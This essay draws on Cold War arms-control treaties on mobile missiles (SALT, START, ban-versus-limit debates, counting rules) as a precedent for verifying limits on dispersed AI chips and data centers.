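# Arms control rules for mobile missiles as a precedent for verifying dispersed AI compute

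## Why mobility makes missiles and computers hard to count

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile that can reach another continent. Some ICBMs stand in silos, which are fixed underground shafts. Others ride on mobile launchers, which are trucks or railcars that can carry and launch a missile. Between 1972 and 2010, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed a series of treaties limiting ICBMs. Mobile ICBMs gave negotiators particular trouble because being hard to find protects them from attack but also makes them difficult for a treaty partner to count.

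The computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models could pose a similar problem. Most of the powerful ones are in large buildings that are easy to find and bomb. A government that feared an attack might spread its computers over many sites or put some in containers. If it had also agreed to limit its total computing power, the other parties would have to check the total across computers it had deliberately scattered. The missile treaties are relevant because they eventually allowed missiles to be scattered, under rules meant to keep the total known.

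### Counting silos from space

Verification is how one country assesses whether another is keeping to an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report to the US Congress, explains that the two powers got most of their information from "national technical means", which were their own photographic satellites, radars and electronic surveillance, operated from outside the other country's territory. Both would have run these systems for ordinary intelligence even without a treaty.

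Silos suit this method well. They take heavy machinery and a long time to dig, each has a large door at the surface, and they never move. An analyst can number the silos in one set of photographs, find them again in the next, and spot any new digging. The photographs do not show whether a silo holds a missile, but the parties to a treaty can agree to presume that every silo does.

The first agreements relied on national technical means alone. The Soviet Union had refused inspections for fear of espionage, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Each side instead promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide its forces in ways that would impede verification.

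A silo's fixed location makes it easy to count but also easy to target. The U.S. Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) dates the American search for other ways of basing missiles to the mid-1960s, when it became clear that fixed targets would eventually be vulnerable. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a recent study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, modeled an American strike on China's silos with submarine-launched missiles. Even if China filled its new silo fields with armed missiles over the next decade, no more than two or three ICBMs survived in the model. China could avoid that result by launching its missiles while the attack was on its way, but doing so requires good early warning and carries obvious dangers.

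### A missile that moves

The Soviet Union built road-mobile missile launchers for survivability, the ability of a force to remain usable after an attack, according to the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. In the mid-1980s the Soviet military began to deploy the SS-25, a road-mobile ICBM with one warhead, and the SS-24, a rail-mobile ICBM with ten. An attacker can find a silo on a map, but has to know where a mobile launcher is at that moment to destroy it.

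Mobility gives less protection than this suggests. A launcher that stays in its garrison is as exposed as a silo, and more fragile. One that leaves seldom travels alone. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) describes a convoy with a guard force and often a separate warhead crew, whose communications an enemy can intercept and whose vehicles it can follow. Sensors have also improved. The essay *AI and ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) cites researchers who think a moderately large fleet of radar satellites could watch most of the likely deployment areas almost continuously. Mobile missiles therefore survive by keeping an enemy unsure where they are, and better sensors reduce that uncertainty.

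A treaty partner cannot easily count launchers that move. Suppose a satellite photographs nine launchers near one town on Monday and nine near another town, 300 kilometers away, on Thursday. The owner may have nine launchers or eighteen, and may have more hidden under trees or in sheds. Even an accurate count of launchers would not give the number of missiles, because a crew could fire one missile and reload the launcher from a hidden store. American analysts worried about this during the negotiations of the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service. They could not count the missiles by watching the factories from space, because satellites were not always overhead and the traffic was too heavy to tell which vehicles carried missiles. The United States therefore did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had already built.

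The number of launchers and their positions are separate pieces of information, so a state can let its treaty partner verify that it owns nine launchers, and even learn where they are based in peacetime, without revealing where they will be when a war begins. American planners tried to design the new MX missile system around this distinction. In 1979 President Carter announced that the missiles would move among a much larger number of shelters, so that an attacker would have to strike every shelter. *The MX Weapon System*, a 1981 report by GAO, the congressional auditor, predicted that the main method of treaty verification would prevent the undetected deployment of extra missiles. It also followed the program's work on the "preservation of location uncertainty". President Reagan rejected the shelter scheme in October 1981.

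The later treaties made the same distinction. They forbade concealment that would impede verification by satellite, but exempted cover and concealment at ICBM bases and in deployment areas, the regions where mobile launchers could make routine movements. So the treaties needed other ways to keep the count accurate, and most of their provisions for mobile missiles served that purpose.

### The agreements from SALT I to New START

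The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced SALT I, which froze the number of ballistic missile launchers in 1972. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have barred the deployment of mobile ICBM launchers for a few years, but it never entered into force. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of shorter-range missiles and brought inspectors onto each side's territory, including a permanent post outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 permitted mobile ICBMs but limited each side to 1,100 warheads on them. According to the official commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, neither side exceeded that limit at signature. START expired in December 2009. New START, signed in April 2010 and in force from February 2011, kept a simpler version of START's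 checks until Russia suspended participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026.

### AI chips, data centers and dispersed compute

An AI chip is a specialized processor for training or running AI models, and "compute" is the capacity these chips provide. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together, usually housed in data centers, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections. A 100-megawatt AI data center draws about as much power as the city of Dayton, Ohio, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025).

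Because of these physical demands, people who think about AI treaties concentrate on compute. Inspectors can count chips and governments can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. It also lists detectability among the advantages of focusing on compute, because large-scale AI development needs large clusters of machines. Dispersing the machines would erode that advantage. Even in a big data center, chips are harder to count from above than missiles in silos, because each silo holds one missile, while the roof of a data hall gives only a rough idea of how many chips are under it.

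A state can disperse compute in two ways. The first is to build many fixed sites of modest size. This used to be a serious handicap for training a large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but engineers are learning to train across distant sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers.

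A state can instead make the sites movable. TechRadar's *Palantir debuts 'war' data center in a container* describes standard shipping containers that hold advanced Nvidia chips with their own storage, networking and cooling. The software company Palantir and its partner Armada have begun deploying them in combat zones. The Washington Times (2026) reported that by July 2026 the US military was using rugged mobile data centers in several parts of the world and defense companies were competing to supply them. This equipment runs models and processes data close to the fighting, but training a leading model in a fleet of containers remains hypothetical.

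In a hypothetical agreement, State A may have up to 1,000,000 reference-chip units, each equal to the capacity of one chip of an agreed model. It declares 50 sites with 20,000 units each. An attacker who destroyed five sites would remove a tenth of State A's compute, but would remove all of it if State A had put everything into five large sites. However, State A's treaty partners have to check 50 sites. A secret 51st site of the same size would put State A only 2 percent over its limit and would be no more conspicuous from outside than the others. If some of the units traveled in containers, the partners would also face the same counting problem as inspectors who can't tell whether there are nine launchers or eighteen.

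### Why a state might want to disperse

The fear of attack has a recent basis. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, identifies this as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking and payments failed. Commercial data centers are large and relatively fragile and have no dedicated air defenses, and The Conversation (2026) expects them to be targets again. However, the Gulf sites served ordinary cloud customers, so this was hardly an attack on AI training, and RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether any military work ran there.

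*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state close to dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its projects, and that the threat of sabotage gives those rivals leverage to demand inspections. It recommends building large data centers in remote places, as the superpowers placed missile silos away from cities. Doing so would spare civilians but would not hide the data centers.

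*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a modeling exercise, estimates that most of a country's AI compute sits in a few dozen places. Yet destroying even 90 percent of it caused only a short delay in the model, because each year's new chips outweighed the loss. The delay was longer when the attacker also struck chip factories or repeatedly hit new data centers, and the essay estimates that such campaigns would cause an overall delay of about one to five years. It also predicts that the attacked country would move its leading projects into dispersed, hardened facilities.

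On those figures, growth protects a state better than dispersal does. But a state that has accepted a treaty limit on compute cannot rely on ever larger deliveries of new chips to make up for its losses, so the survival of its existing chips matters more. The limit could therefore give the state a stronger reason to disperse them.

Dispersal costs more, and not every state would pay for it. Viktor Mayer-Schoenberger of Oxford, quoted in the blog post *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures*, considers many small data centers more resilient but more expensive and complex to build and maintain. Some of the enthusiasm for dispersal is also commercial. A War on the Rocks article urging governments to seek "digital strategic depth through dispersion" was written by a Microsoft employee, who discloses the interest. A cheaper, partial alternative is to move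 the work instead of the chips. After the Gulf strikes, Amazon advised customers to shift their work to data centers in other regions. The work moved without the chips, which no missile force can imitate, but this helps only an owner with spare chips elsewhere.

### The missile precedent in writing on AI treaties

As of December 2026, no treaty in force limits AI compute. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari discuss a future AI treaty in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, written after a research workshop in April 2026, but leave aside whether the United States and China could agree on one.

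Proposals for such a treaty borrow freely from the missile agreements, especially their inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) models data center visits on New START's 18 inspections a year, which had the narrow task of counting specific hardware. It also suggests continuous monitoring of chip plants, like START's monitoring of certain facilities. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, which MIRI also published, describes START-like visits in which inspectors would count chips and install cameras. Andersson Sundén and colleagues begin with the Americans who lived beside the Votkinsk plant, and want an AI treaty to protect national technical means as the missile treaties did.

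Baker makes the most detailed comparison. Baker reasons that if Washington and Moscow could tell each other where their nuclear bases were, states could bear to disclose the locations of their data centers. Baker also notes that START let a party suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its forces in a crisis. Baker's lessons for AI cover secrecy, cost and legal precedent but leave out this crisis rule. Nobody appears to have worked out what START's rules on basing and moving mobile launchers would mean for compute.

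*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites SALT and START as precedents, but it proposes gathering AI chips into declared facilities so that inspectors could confirm their presence and activity. This would make verification easier, but it would also give an attacker a short list of targets, which a state that fears attack may refuse to accept. Scher and Thiergart's approach leaves more room for dispersal because it would mainly track the chips themselves, starting from their narrow supply chain, rather than rely on detecting secret data centers.

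A more basic objection is that nuclear experience may not transfer to AI at all. Nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no comparable way to detect harmful behavior in an AI system before it occurs. This objection is sound for treaties about what models do, but much weaker for limits on the number of chips, where the missile precedent is most useful.

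The parties to an agreement on dispersed compute would have to settle much the same questions as the parties to the missile treaties. They would have to decide whether to ban dispersal or limit it, what unit to count, and how much to assume each site or container holds. They would need an independent count of new chips at the factory and a way to track each chip from there to a data center. They would have to agree where an owner may keep its chips, what notice it must give before moving them, and how far it may disperse them in a crisis. Because a chip can do different work from one day to the next, they would also have to decide whether to check what it is doing. Each party would still have to judge from incomplete evidence whether the others were complying, and decide how large a hidden stock it could tolerate.

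## Choosing between a ban and a limit

States negotiating over a weapon that is hard to count must first decide whether to ban it or limit it. A ban is easier to verify in one respect, because a single photograph of a launcher proves a violation. Under a limit of 100 launchers, the same photograph proves nothing until someone has counted the rest. But a ban on mobile missiles also removes the protection that mobility gives. Between 1972 and 1991 the United States changed its position several times, partly because it had doubts about verification and partly because it came to want mobile missiles of its own.

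### A warning in 1972 and a short ban in 1979

SALT I's agreement on offensive missiles barred both sides from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers but did not cover mobile ones. On May 20, 1972, six days before the signing, the American delegation withdrew its proposal for an explicit ban on mobile launchers. It instead made a unilateral statement that the United States would leave the question to later talks, but that if the Soviet Union deployed operational land-mobile launchers in the meantime, the United States would consider this inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The Soviet Union did not endorse the statement, so it was only a nonbinding warning.

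In November 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on an outline for SALT II that limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers. Firmage and Henry, in *Vladivostok and Beyond* (1975), explain that the outline counted land-mobile missiles toward the 2,400 rather than prohibiting them. The United States published its own understanding that any such missiles would have to stand in the open, on railroad cars or trucks, so that satellites could see them.

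SALT II itself went back to a ban, though a brief one. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* includes a protocol in which each side undertook not to deploy mobile ICBM launchers or flight-test ICBMs from them until December 31, 1981, four years before the treaty was to end. The official history reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists adds that the two sides could continue development short of flight tests, and that they meant to settle the matter in a third round of talks. If they had not settled it when the protocol lapsed, mobile launchers would count under the treaty's ordinary limits on ICBM launchers, unless both sides agreed to exclude them. Only mobile launchers for "heavy" ICBMs, the largest class, were banned for the whole life of the treaty.

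This temporary ban constrained neither side much, because the missiles at the center of the later argument, the American MX and the Soviet SS-24 and SS-25, all first flew after 1981. The protocol postponed the choice between a ban and a limit until both countries had more at stake.

### The SS-16 and the charge about Plesetsk

The SS-16, a Soviet ICBM with a single warhead and designed for a mobile launcher, needed immediate limits because the Soviet Union had already flight-tested it. In SALT II, the Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy the missile through 1985. It also promised not to produce the missile's third stage, its reentry vehicle (the part that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere) or the device that aimed the reentry vehicle.

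The reason was the SS-20, a shorter-range mobile missile that SALT II did not limit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the SS-16 and SS-20 appeared to share several components, and the United States expected great difficulty telling their deployments apart. The ban on the SS-16's third stage fits this concern, because the SS-20 had only two stages. Without a supply of third stages, the Soviet Union could not easily turn its permitted SS-20s into ICBMs.

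In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken this promise at Plesetsk, a missile test range in northern Russia. In a fact sheet, the administration called the activities there a "probable violation" but conceded that the evidence was "somewhat ambiguous" and that it could not reach a definitive conclusion (Reagan Library, 1984). The fact sheet did not describe the evidence or give a number of missiles. The legal basis was also awkward because SALT II had never entered into force. The administration argued that the Soviet Union had a duty under international law until 1981 not to defeat the purpose of a treaty it had signed, and a political commitment after that to observe the terms.

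A second report to Congress (Reagan Library, 1985) repeated the finding in February 1985 without strengthening it. Some critics of the Soviet Union were much more certain. A list that a senator placed in the Congressional Record alleged that the Soviets had secretly deployed 100 to 200 SS-16s at Plesetsk.

The CIA's *Soviet Mobile Missile Activity*, a classified summary for the last three months of 1984, lists four mobile ICBM bases at Plesetsk. But Plesetsk was also a test range, where one would expect to find mobile launchers, garages and crews in training, so American analysts could not conclude from their presence that SS-16s were on combat duty.

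The politics of the reports were another reason for caution. *Arms experts fault report* (The Press, 1985) quotes an American official who called the administration's next set of charges, issued in December 1985, a "political document" that did not give a balanced picture. The official was describing the whole report, not the SS-16 charge in particular. The other charges from 1984 are a better guide, and *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a State Department review, traces what became of them. The administration had said in 1984 that a radar at Krasnoyarsk "almost certainly" violated a treaty, and the Soviet foreign minister eventually admitted that it did. It had also said that Soviet nuclear tests had "likely" exceeded an agreed size, but joint experiments with the Soviet Union from 1987 showed that they had not. The administration had described its evidence on the tests in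 almost the same words as its evidence on the SS-16, as ambiguous and short of a definitive conclusion.

The SS-16 rule set the permitted number of missiles at zero, so one confirmed missile on a deployed launcher would have proved a violation. American intelligence still could not prove one publicly, because the forbidden missile resembled a permitted one and the suspected site had a legitimate use. Under a ban, verifiers don't need a complete count, but they still have to identify what a photograph shows.

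### How the United States gave up its ban

The next two Soviet mobile missiles caused a different dispute. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light ICBM, and the Soviet Union named the SS-24 as its choice. The United States argued that the SS-25 was a second new type, which the Soviet Union denied. The administration called it a probable violation in 1984 and a violation in 1985. *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confirmed the SS-25's deployment and noted that it could be kept in garages with sliding roofs. The legal complaint was about the missile's type, not its mobility. The protocol's ban on mobile launchers would have expired in 1981 even if SALT II had entered into force, so no agreed rule banned mobile launchers when the first SS-25 regiments entered service in 1985.

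In the START talks on November 1, 1985, the United States proposed banning all mobile ICBMs. It was also paying to develop two of its own. An internal paper in the State Department's published records puts fiscal year 1988 funding at $700 million for Midgetman, a small road-mobile missile with one warhead, and $350 million for a plan to keep MX missiles on trains. In April 1989, President George H. W. Bush decided to ask Congress to fund both, while American negotiators were demanding a ban on mobile ICBMs.

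Bush's advisers took up the contradiction shortly before the talks resumed on June 19, 1989. In *Note From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Scowcroft recommended keeping the ban until Congress had acted on the missile program and the government had resolved its verification concerns. The Defense Department, the military chiefs and the State Department also wanted to keep it for the time being. Only the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency favored allowing both kinds of mobile missile at once, within limits.

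The papers attached to Scowcroft's note set out the arguments on each side. Those who wanted to drop the ban thought it conflicted with the treaty's purpose of making a first strike less attractive, because mobile missiles were more likely to survive one. Opponents of the ban also doubted that Congress would keep paying for expensive missiles whose only use was to be bargained away.

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney argued for delay. He said the ban was the main leverage the United States had to make Moscow accept effective verification, and that it would lose this leverage if it gave up the ban first. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency both considered the proposed verification plan inadequate. If Congress also refused to pay for American mobile missiles, only the Soviet Union would have them under the treaty, with limits that nobody could check. Cheney did not believe the Senate would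 approve such a treaty.

Another option was a compromise that would have permitted mobile missiles with one warhead and banned those with several. It would have allowed Midgetman and the SS-25 and forbidden the SS-24 and the MX on trains. Its supporters argued that each SS-24 that escaped detection would add ten warheads to the Soviet force, while each SS-25 would add only one. Its opponents replied that Midgetman would not be ready until the mid-to-late 1990s, and feared that giving up the MX trains would break the coalition in Congress that supported both programs.

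The ban lasted three more months. In September 1989, Secretary of State James Baker announced that the United States would change its position to break the deadlock, two days before he met Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Changes Missile Stand in Negotiations*. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Not Dragging Feet but Is Cautious on New Arms Pact* reported that the United States would drop its demand for a ban once Congress funded an American mobile missile. The half of Cheney's case that concerned Congress thus became a formal condition, and the verification rules still had to be negotiated.

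A ceiling replaced the ban. The Soviet Union had proposed a limit of 1,600 warheads on mobile ICBMs, and American officials had discussed figures between 500 and 1,000. The Americans chose their figures mainly to hold the Soviet Union to no more than the United States planned to build, rather than by what satellites or inspectors could check. According to Scowcroft's papers, verification was no longer the main consideration once the number of launchers reached several hundred. Fifty MX missiles on trains would use up 500 warheads, so 800 was the lowest limit that left reasonable room for Midgetman. START set the limit at 1,100. The negotiators also worked on a cap for spare missiles, which Burt, in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation*, put at 250 non-deployed mobile ICBMs.

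The United States then chose to give the Soviets the monopoly Cheney had feared. Within two months of signing START in July 1991, Bush canceled the MX trains and the mobile version of Midgetman, and the United States never deployed a mobile ICBM. The Senate still approved the treaty, which by then contained the inspections and monitoring that had been missing in 1989. Ford, who is otherwise harsh about Moscow's record, counts START among the agreements with which Russia consistently complied. This is good evidence that a limit on mobile missiles could work, but weaker evidence that it would have held under strain, because the treaty operated during the friendliest years in the two countries' relations.

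### A draft treaty that would gather the chips together

Writers on AI treaties face the same choice, and the most fully drafted proposal is closer to a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is meant to stop work toward AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Within 120 days, each country would have to house every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s in a facility declared to a new international technical body. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a bigger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

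The draft sets no maximum number of sites, so State A could at first keep its 50 sites of 20,000 units each open if it declared them. But the draft forbids a country from spreading its chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the technical body could order State A to consolidate further. The United States and China, the first members of the executive council, could each veto such an order, but any other country would have to obey it unless one of them objected. The technical body would also have to approve each transfer of chips in containers in advance. In effect, the draft bans mobile compute and allows fixed, dispersed sites until the technical body orders a country to consolidate them.

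The first reason the draft gives is verification. Inspectors would have to visit the chips, because current ones lack the security features that would make remote checks trustworthy. For now, the draft considers centralization the only feasible course short of destroying the world's stock of AI chips. It expects this to change. Dependable monitoring built into the chips might take two to five years to develop, and making new chips or refitting old ones would take more time. After that, centralization might no longer be necessary.

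The other reason is breakout, a dash to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it. Chips in a few known places are easier to watch and disable. The draft treats this vulnerability as an advantage, because a country that knows others can shut down its data centers has less reason to attempt a breakout. It does not call for sites to be far from cities, on the expectation that others could shut them down without much harm to people nearby. It notes that another agreement might instead treat AI data centers as military facilities.

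Groups of 16 or fewer chips could stay outside the system. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed that number. According to the draft, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the amount of computation at which a training run must be monitored, and two years to reach the amount that is prohibited. A country could try to exploit the exemption by breaking up its data centers, though State A would need 62,500 groups of 16 to hold its million units. The draft forbids this, along with networking small groups together or rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring.

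Enforcing such a low threshold would be hard. According to the draft, sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find, sites with 10,000 are probably easy, and sites with 1,000 may or may not be, while sites with fewer than 100 are likely to be quite difficult. The strictest part of the rule therefore applies to the sites that other countries are least able to find.

### Whether to permit declared dispersal

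The alternative is to let a country spread its chips as widely as it likes within an agreed total, so long as it declares every site and admits inspectors. The argument for this resembles the one Bush's advisers heard in 1989. A country that fears attack may refuse to sign a treaty that requires it to centralize its chips, or may sign and keep a hidden reserve. It has less reason to do either if it can disperse its chips openly.

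The comparison with missiles is imperfect here. A missile that can survive a first strike deters the strike because its owner can fire back, whereas chips that survive an attack only reduce what the attacker gains. That reduction matters most to a country that cannot replace its losses quickly, either because of a treaty limit or because it lacks access to chip factories.

The choice depends largely on the treaty's purpose. If its members believe, as the draft's preamble states, that a single breakout could kill everyone, they will want every data center to be easy to disable, which dispersal would prevent. If they are rivals who only want to hold each other to a ceiling, each will see its own vulnerability as a disadvantage and will want something in return. Under the draft, China and the United States would each leave their data centers open to attack by the other. Two powers of similar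 strength might accept that exchange, but a third country that cannot strike either has less reason to.

A ban's advantage over a limit in detecting violations is smaller for chips than for missiles. Both systems require countries to declare sites with 20,000 chips, so finding an undeclared one would reveal a violation under either. Both also face the difficulty that arose over the SS-16, because an AI data center can look like an ordinary one from outside. The promise on the SS-16 covered production and testing as well as deployment, so a flight test or a newly made third stage would have been evidence of cheating. But under a ban on dispersal, factories could still lawfully make AI chips, and only the chips' location could be illegal.

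Centralization does help indirectly. With five declared sites, shipments of chips or cooling equipment to anywhere else would stand out, but with 50 they would look normal, and chips could go missing from ten times as many places. An agreement that allows dispersal therefore has to require better records and more inspection, as START did.

The missile negotiations also suggest arrangements between the two extremes, such as the compromise of 1989, which would have allowed mobile missiles, which are hard to count, only in the form where a mistake mattered least. For compute, this would mean a size limit on sites that are hard to inspect. A hidden site of 2,000 units would put State A only 0.2 percent over its total, compared with 2 percent for a hidden site of 20,000. The drawback is that State A would need ten times as many small sites to hold the same number of chips, and inspectors would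 have to visit them.

Another option is a ban with an end date. Because the draft expects better monitoring within a few years, its members could centralize their chips first and allow dispersal later. Cheney's argument about leverage supports that order, because countries that want to disperse would have a reason to help develop the monitoring. The risk is that members never settle what follows the ban. SALT II left the question of mobile missiles to a third round of talks, which never took place. The treaty did include a partial remedy, a clause that would have brought mobile launchers under the ordinary limits when the ban lapsed. A compute treaty could likewise provide that, if its members agree on nothing else by a set date, dispersed sites become lawful and every chip in them counts toward the total.

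If a treaty only caps compute, letting countries disperse chips among declared, fixed sites of a few thousand chips or more seems better than banning dispersal. Other countries have a reasonable chance of finding undeclared sites of that size, and a state that fears attack could accept the terms. The case for a ban is much stronger for chips in containers, at least until someone shows that inspectors can keep track of them.

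## Choosing what to count and how

A cap on missiles or chips needs a unit and rules for counting it. Satellites cannot see inside a missile launcher, and inspectors cannot open every one. The missile treaties therefore relied on counting rules, which defined what counted as one item and what the parties would presume it contained, whatever was really inside. Even a "warhead" in START was a unit of account, in the words of the official American commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), rather than a physical object.

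### One launcher, one missile

SALT II counted launchers. Under the agreed statements in FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), once a launcher had contained or launched an ICBM, all launchers of that type counted as ICBM launchers wherever they stood, except those used for tests and training. Verifiers did not have to prove that any particular launcher could fire an ICBM. The rule also discouraged experiments with launchers built for shorter-range missiles. If the Soviet Union had fired one ICBM from an SS-20 launcher, its whole fleet of SS-20 launchers would have counted as ICBM launchers.

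START counted a missile and its launcher as a single unit. Under Article III, in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, each deployed launcher counted as containing one missile, so an owner could not reduce the count by saying that some launchers were empty. A missile taken off its launcher but kept at the base still counted as being on the launcher. Otherwise it would have counted twice, once as deployed and once as a spare.

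A similar presumption covered launch canisters. Nearly all Soviet ICBMs left the factory in a canister, a tube in which the missile was transported and stored and from which it could be fired. START presumed that a canister contained a missile from the time it first left the plant where it was loaded until the missile was launched or removed for destruction. The rule was a compromise. Soviet negotiators had insisted throughout the talks that the canister was an inseparable part of the missile, while the Americans wanted effective verification.

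Canisters on museum display and those with training models inside did not count. The exception for training models left a gap, because satellites cannot tell whether a canister holds a training model or a real missile, and START let a party keep training models anywhere. A canister photographed at an undeclared site might therefore hold only a training model. According to the commentary, the other side could raise such a case in the treaty's joint commission, and the owner would then have to try to show that the canister held no real missile, perhaps by offering a special visit.

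### How many warheads to assume

Under START, each missile type had an assigned number of warheads, and every missile of that type counted as carrying that many. The two countries agreed on the numbers for existing types, which were ten for the SS-24 and one for the SS-25. An SS-24 with six warheads would still have counted as ten. The treaty also prohibited them from deploying a missile with more warheads than its assigned number.

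The warhead count for a new type of missile started from the largest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in a flight test. A state could have lowered that count by testing a large missile with only one or two. To counter this, START set a minimum count for most new types, using what negotiators called the 40 percent rule. The minimum was 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight (roughly, its payload) divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. The commentary gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a reentry vehicle of 100 kilograms. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 440 kilograms, enough for 4.4 reentry vehicles, so the missile would count as having at least four warheads, even if it had flown with only one.

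Modern missiles devote about half their throw-weight to reentry vehicles. The Soviet Union insisted that the counting rule assume 40 percent, because some of its missiles were less efficient and might otherwise have been counted as carrying more warheads than they could. Under a separate rule, if a missile's last stage went through the maneuver for releasing a reentry vehicle, that counted as one reentry vehicle even if the stage released nothing.

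The rules for bombers deliberately undercounted warheads. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, although the treaty let them carry up to 20. The Soviet Union received a similar discount. According to the commentary, the rules left room for up to 1,500 uncounted American weapons and 1,440 Soviet ones. An assigned number could therefore be far from the true figure and still be acceptable, as long as both sides knew about the error and benefited from it about equally.

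### Types, and the moment an item starts to count

Assigned numbers are useful only if an observer can tell one type from another. START therefore required canisters and mobile launchers for different types of missile to be "distinguishable". The US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* defines this as differing in function and outward appearance in ways that satellites or, failing that, inspectors can see. The owner chose the distinguishing features. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that the owner did not have to make them visible to satellites, but they had to be meaningful, and a dissatisfied party could take the matter to the joint commission.

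The definitions also treated a modified missile as a new type if its launch weight or length changed by 10 percent, if the diameter of its first stage changed by 5 percent, or if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of propellant. Without such thresholds, the owner of a much larger missile could have called it an old model and kept the old warhead number.

A missile began to count when it first left its factory. A mobile launcher began to count when it left the plant that had mounted its launching mechanism on a truck or railcar, and in most cases it counted as deployed and carrying a missile once it reached its base's maintenance facility. These rules gave inspectors a definite place to begin the count, which is why the United States wanted monitors at the factory gate. A silo began to count when builders had finished digging and poured the concrete, or 12 months after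 they broke ground if that came first, so a state could not avoid counting a silo by leaving it nearly finished.

### The Soviet mobile force in September 1990

The two governments exchanged data on their forces as of September 1, 1990. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* notes that they agreed on the number of warheads per missile type, but that either could still challenge most of the other figures. A summary from FAS lists 33 SS-24s on rail-mobile launchers and 288 SS-25s on road-mobile ones. The count toward START's limit on mobile warheads was

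(33 × 10) + (288 × 1) = 618.

The limit was 1,100, so the Soviet Union could have added 482.

The 33 rail-mobile launchers were about a tenth of the mobile force but carried more than half of its warheads. Another 56 SS-24s stood in silos. Their 560 warheads counted toward START's overall limits but not toward the limit on mobile missile warheads. If the Soviet Union had moved all 56 onto trains, it would have added no new missiles, but its mobile total would have risen to 1,178 warheads, 78 over the limit.

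### Why spares needed their own limits

The ceiling of 1,100 applied only to deployed missiles. START also allowed each side 250 non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers, at most 125 of them for rail-mobile launchers, and 110 non-deployed mobile launchers, at most 18 of them rail-mobile. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these limits were meant either to prevent rapid reloading or to stop a side from adding uncounted missiles and launchers to its deployed force.

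The warhead totals show why negotiators limited both missiles and launchers. With the two Soviet types of 1990, a full allowance of spare missiles could have included 125 SS-24s and 125 SS-25s. Those missiles would have carried 1,375 warheads, more than the entire permitted mobile force. But each missile needed a launcher, so they could not all have joined the force at once. The spare launchers, 18 for SS-24s and 92 for SS-25s, would have added at most 272 warheads.

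Crews might still fire their missiles and reload the same launchers. START banned rapid reloading and the equipment for it. It let a mobile base's maintenance facility hold at most two spare missiles of each type, stored apart from any spare launchers. It also allowed no more than 30 vehicles for carrying missiles to road-mobile launchers and loading them.

The cap of 250 was the only provision in START that could force a party to destroy missiles, since the parties could meet the other limits by destroying launchers. It exempted single-warhead missiles of a type that had been retired from service, which in practice meant the SS-25. In September 1990 both countries were already within the limits on spares, so neither gave up much by agreeing to them.

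### Four possible units for compute

A compute treaty could count chips, server racks, electrical power or operations per second. Counting chips is the simplest method, but chips differ greatly in speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip announced in 2022, is rated at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, announced two years later, is rated at about 2,500 trillion. A state limited to one million chips could replace its H100s with the newer chips and have about two and a half times as much compute without breaking the treaty.

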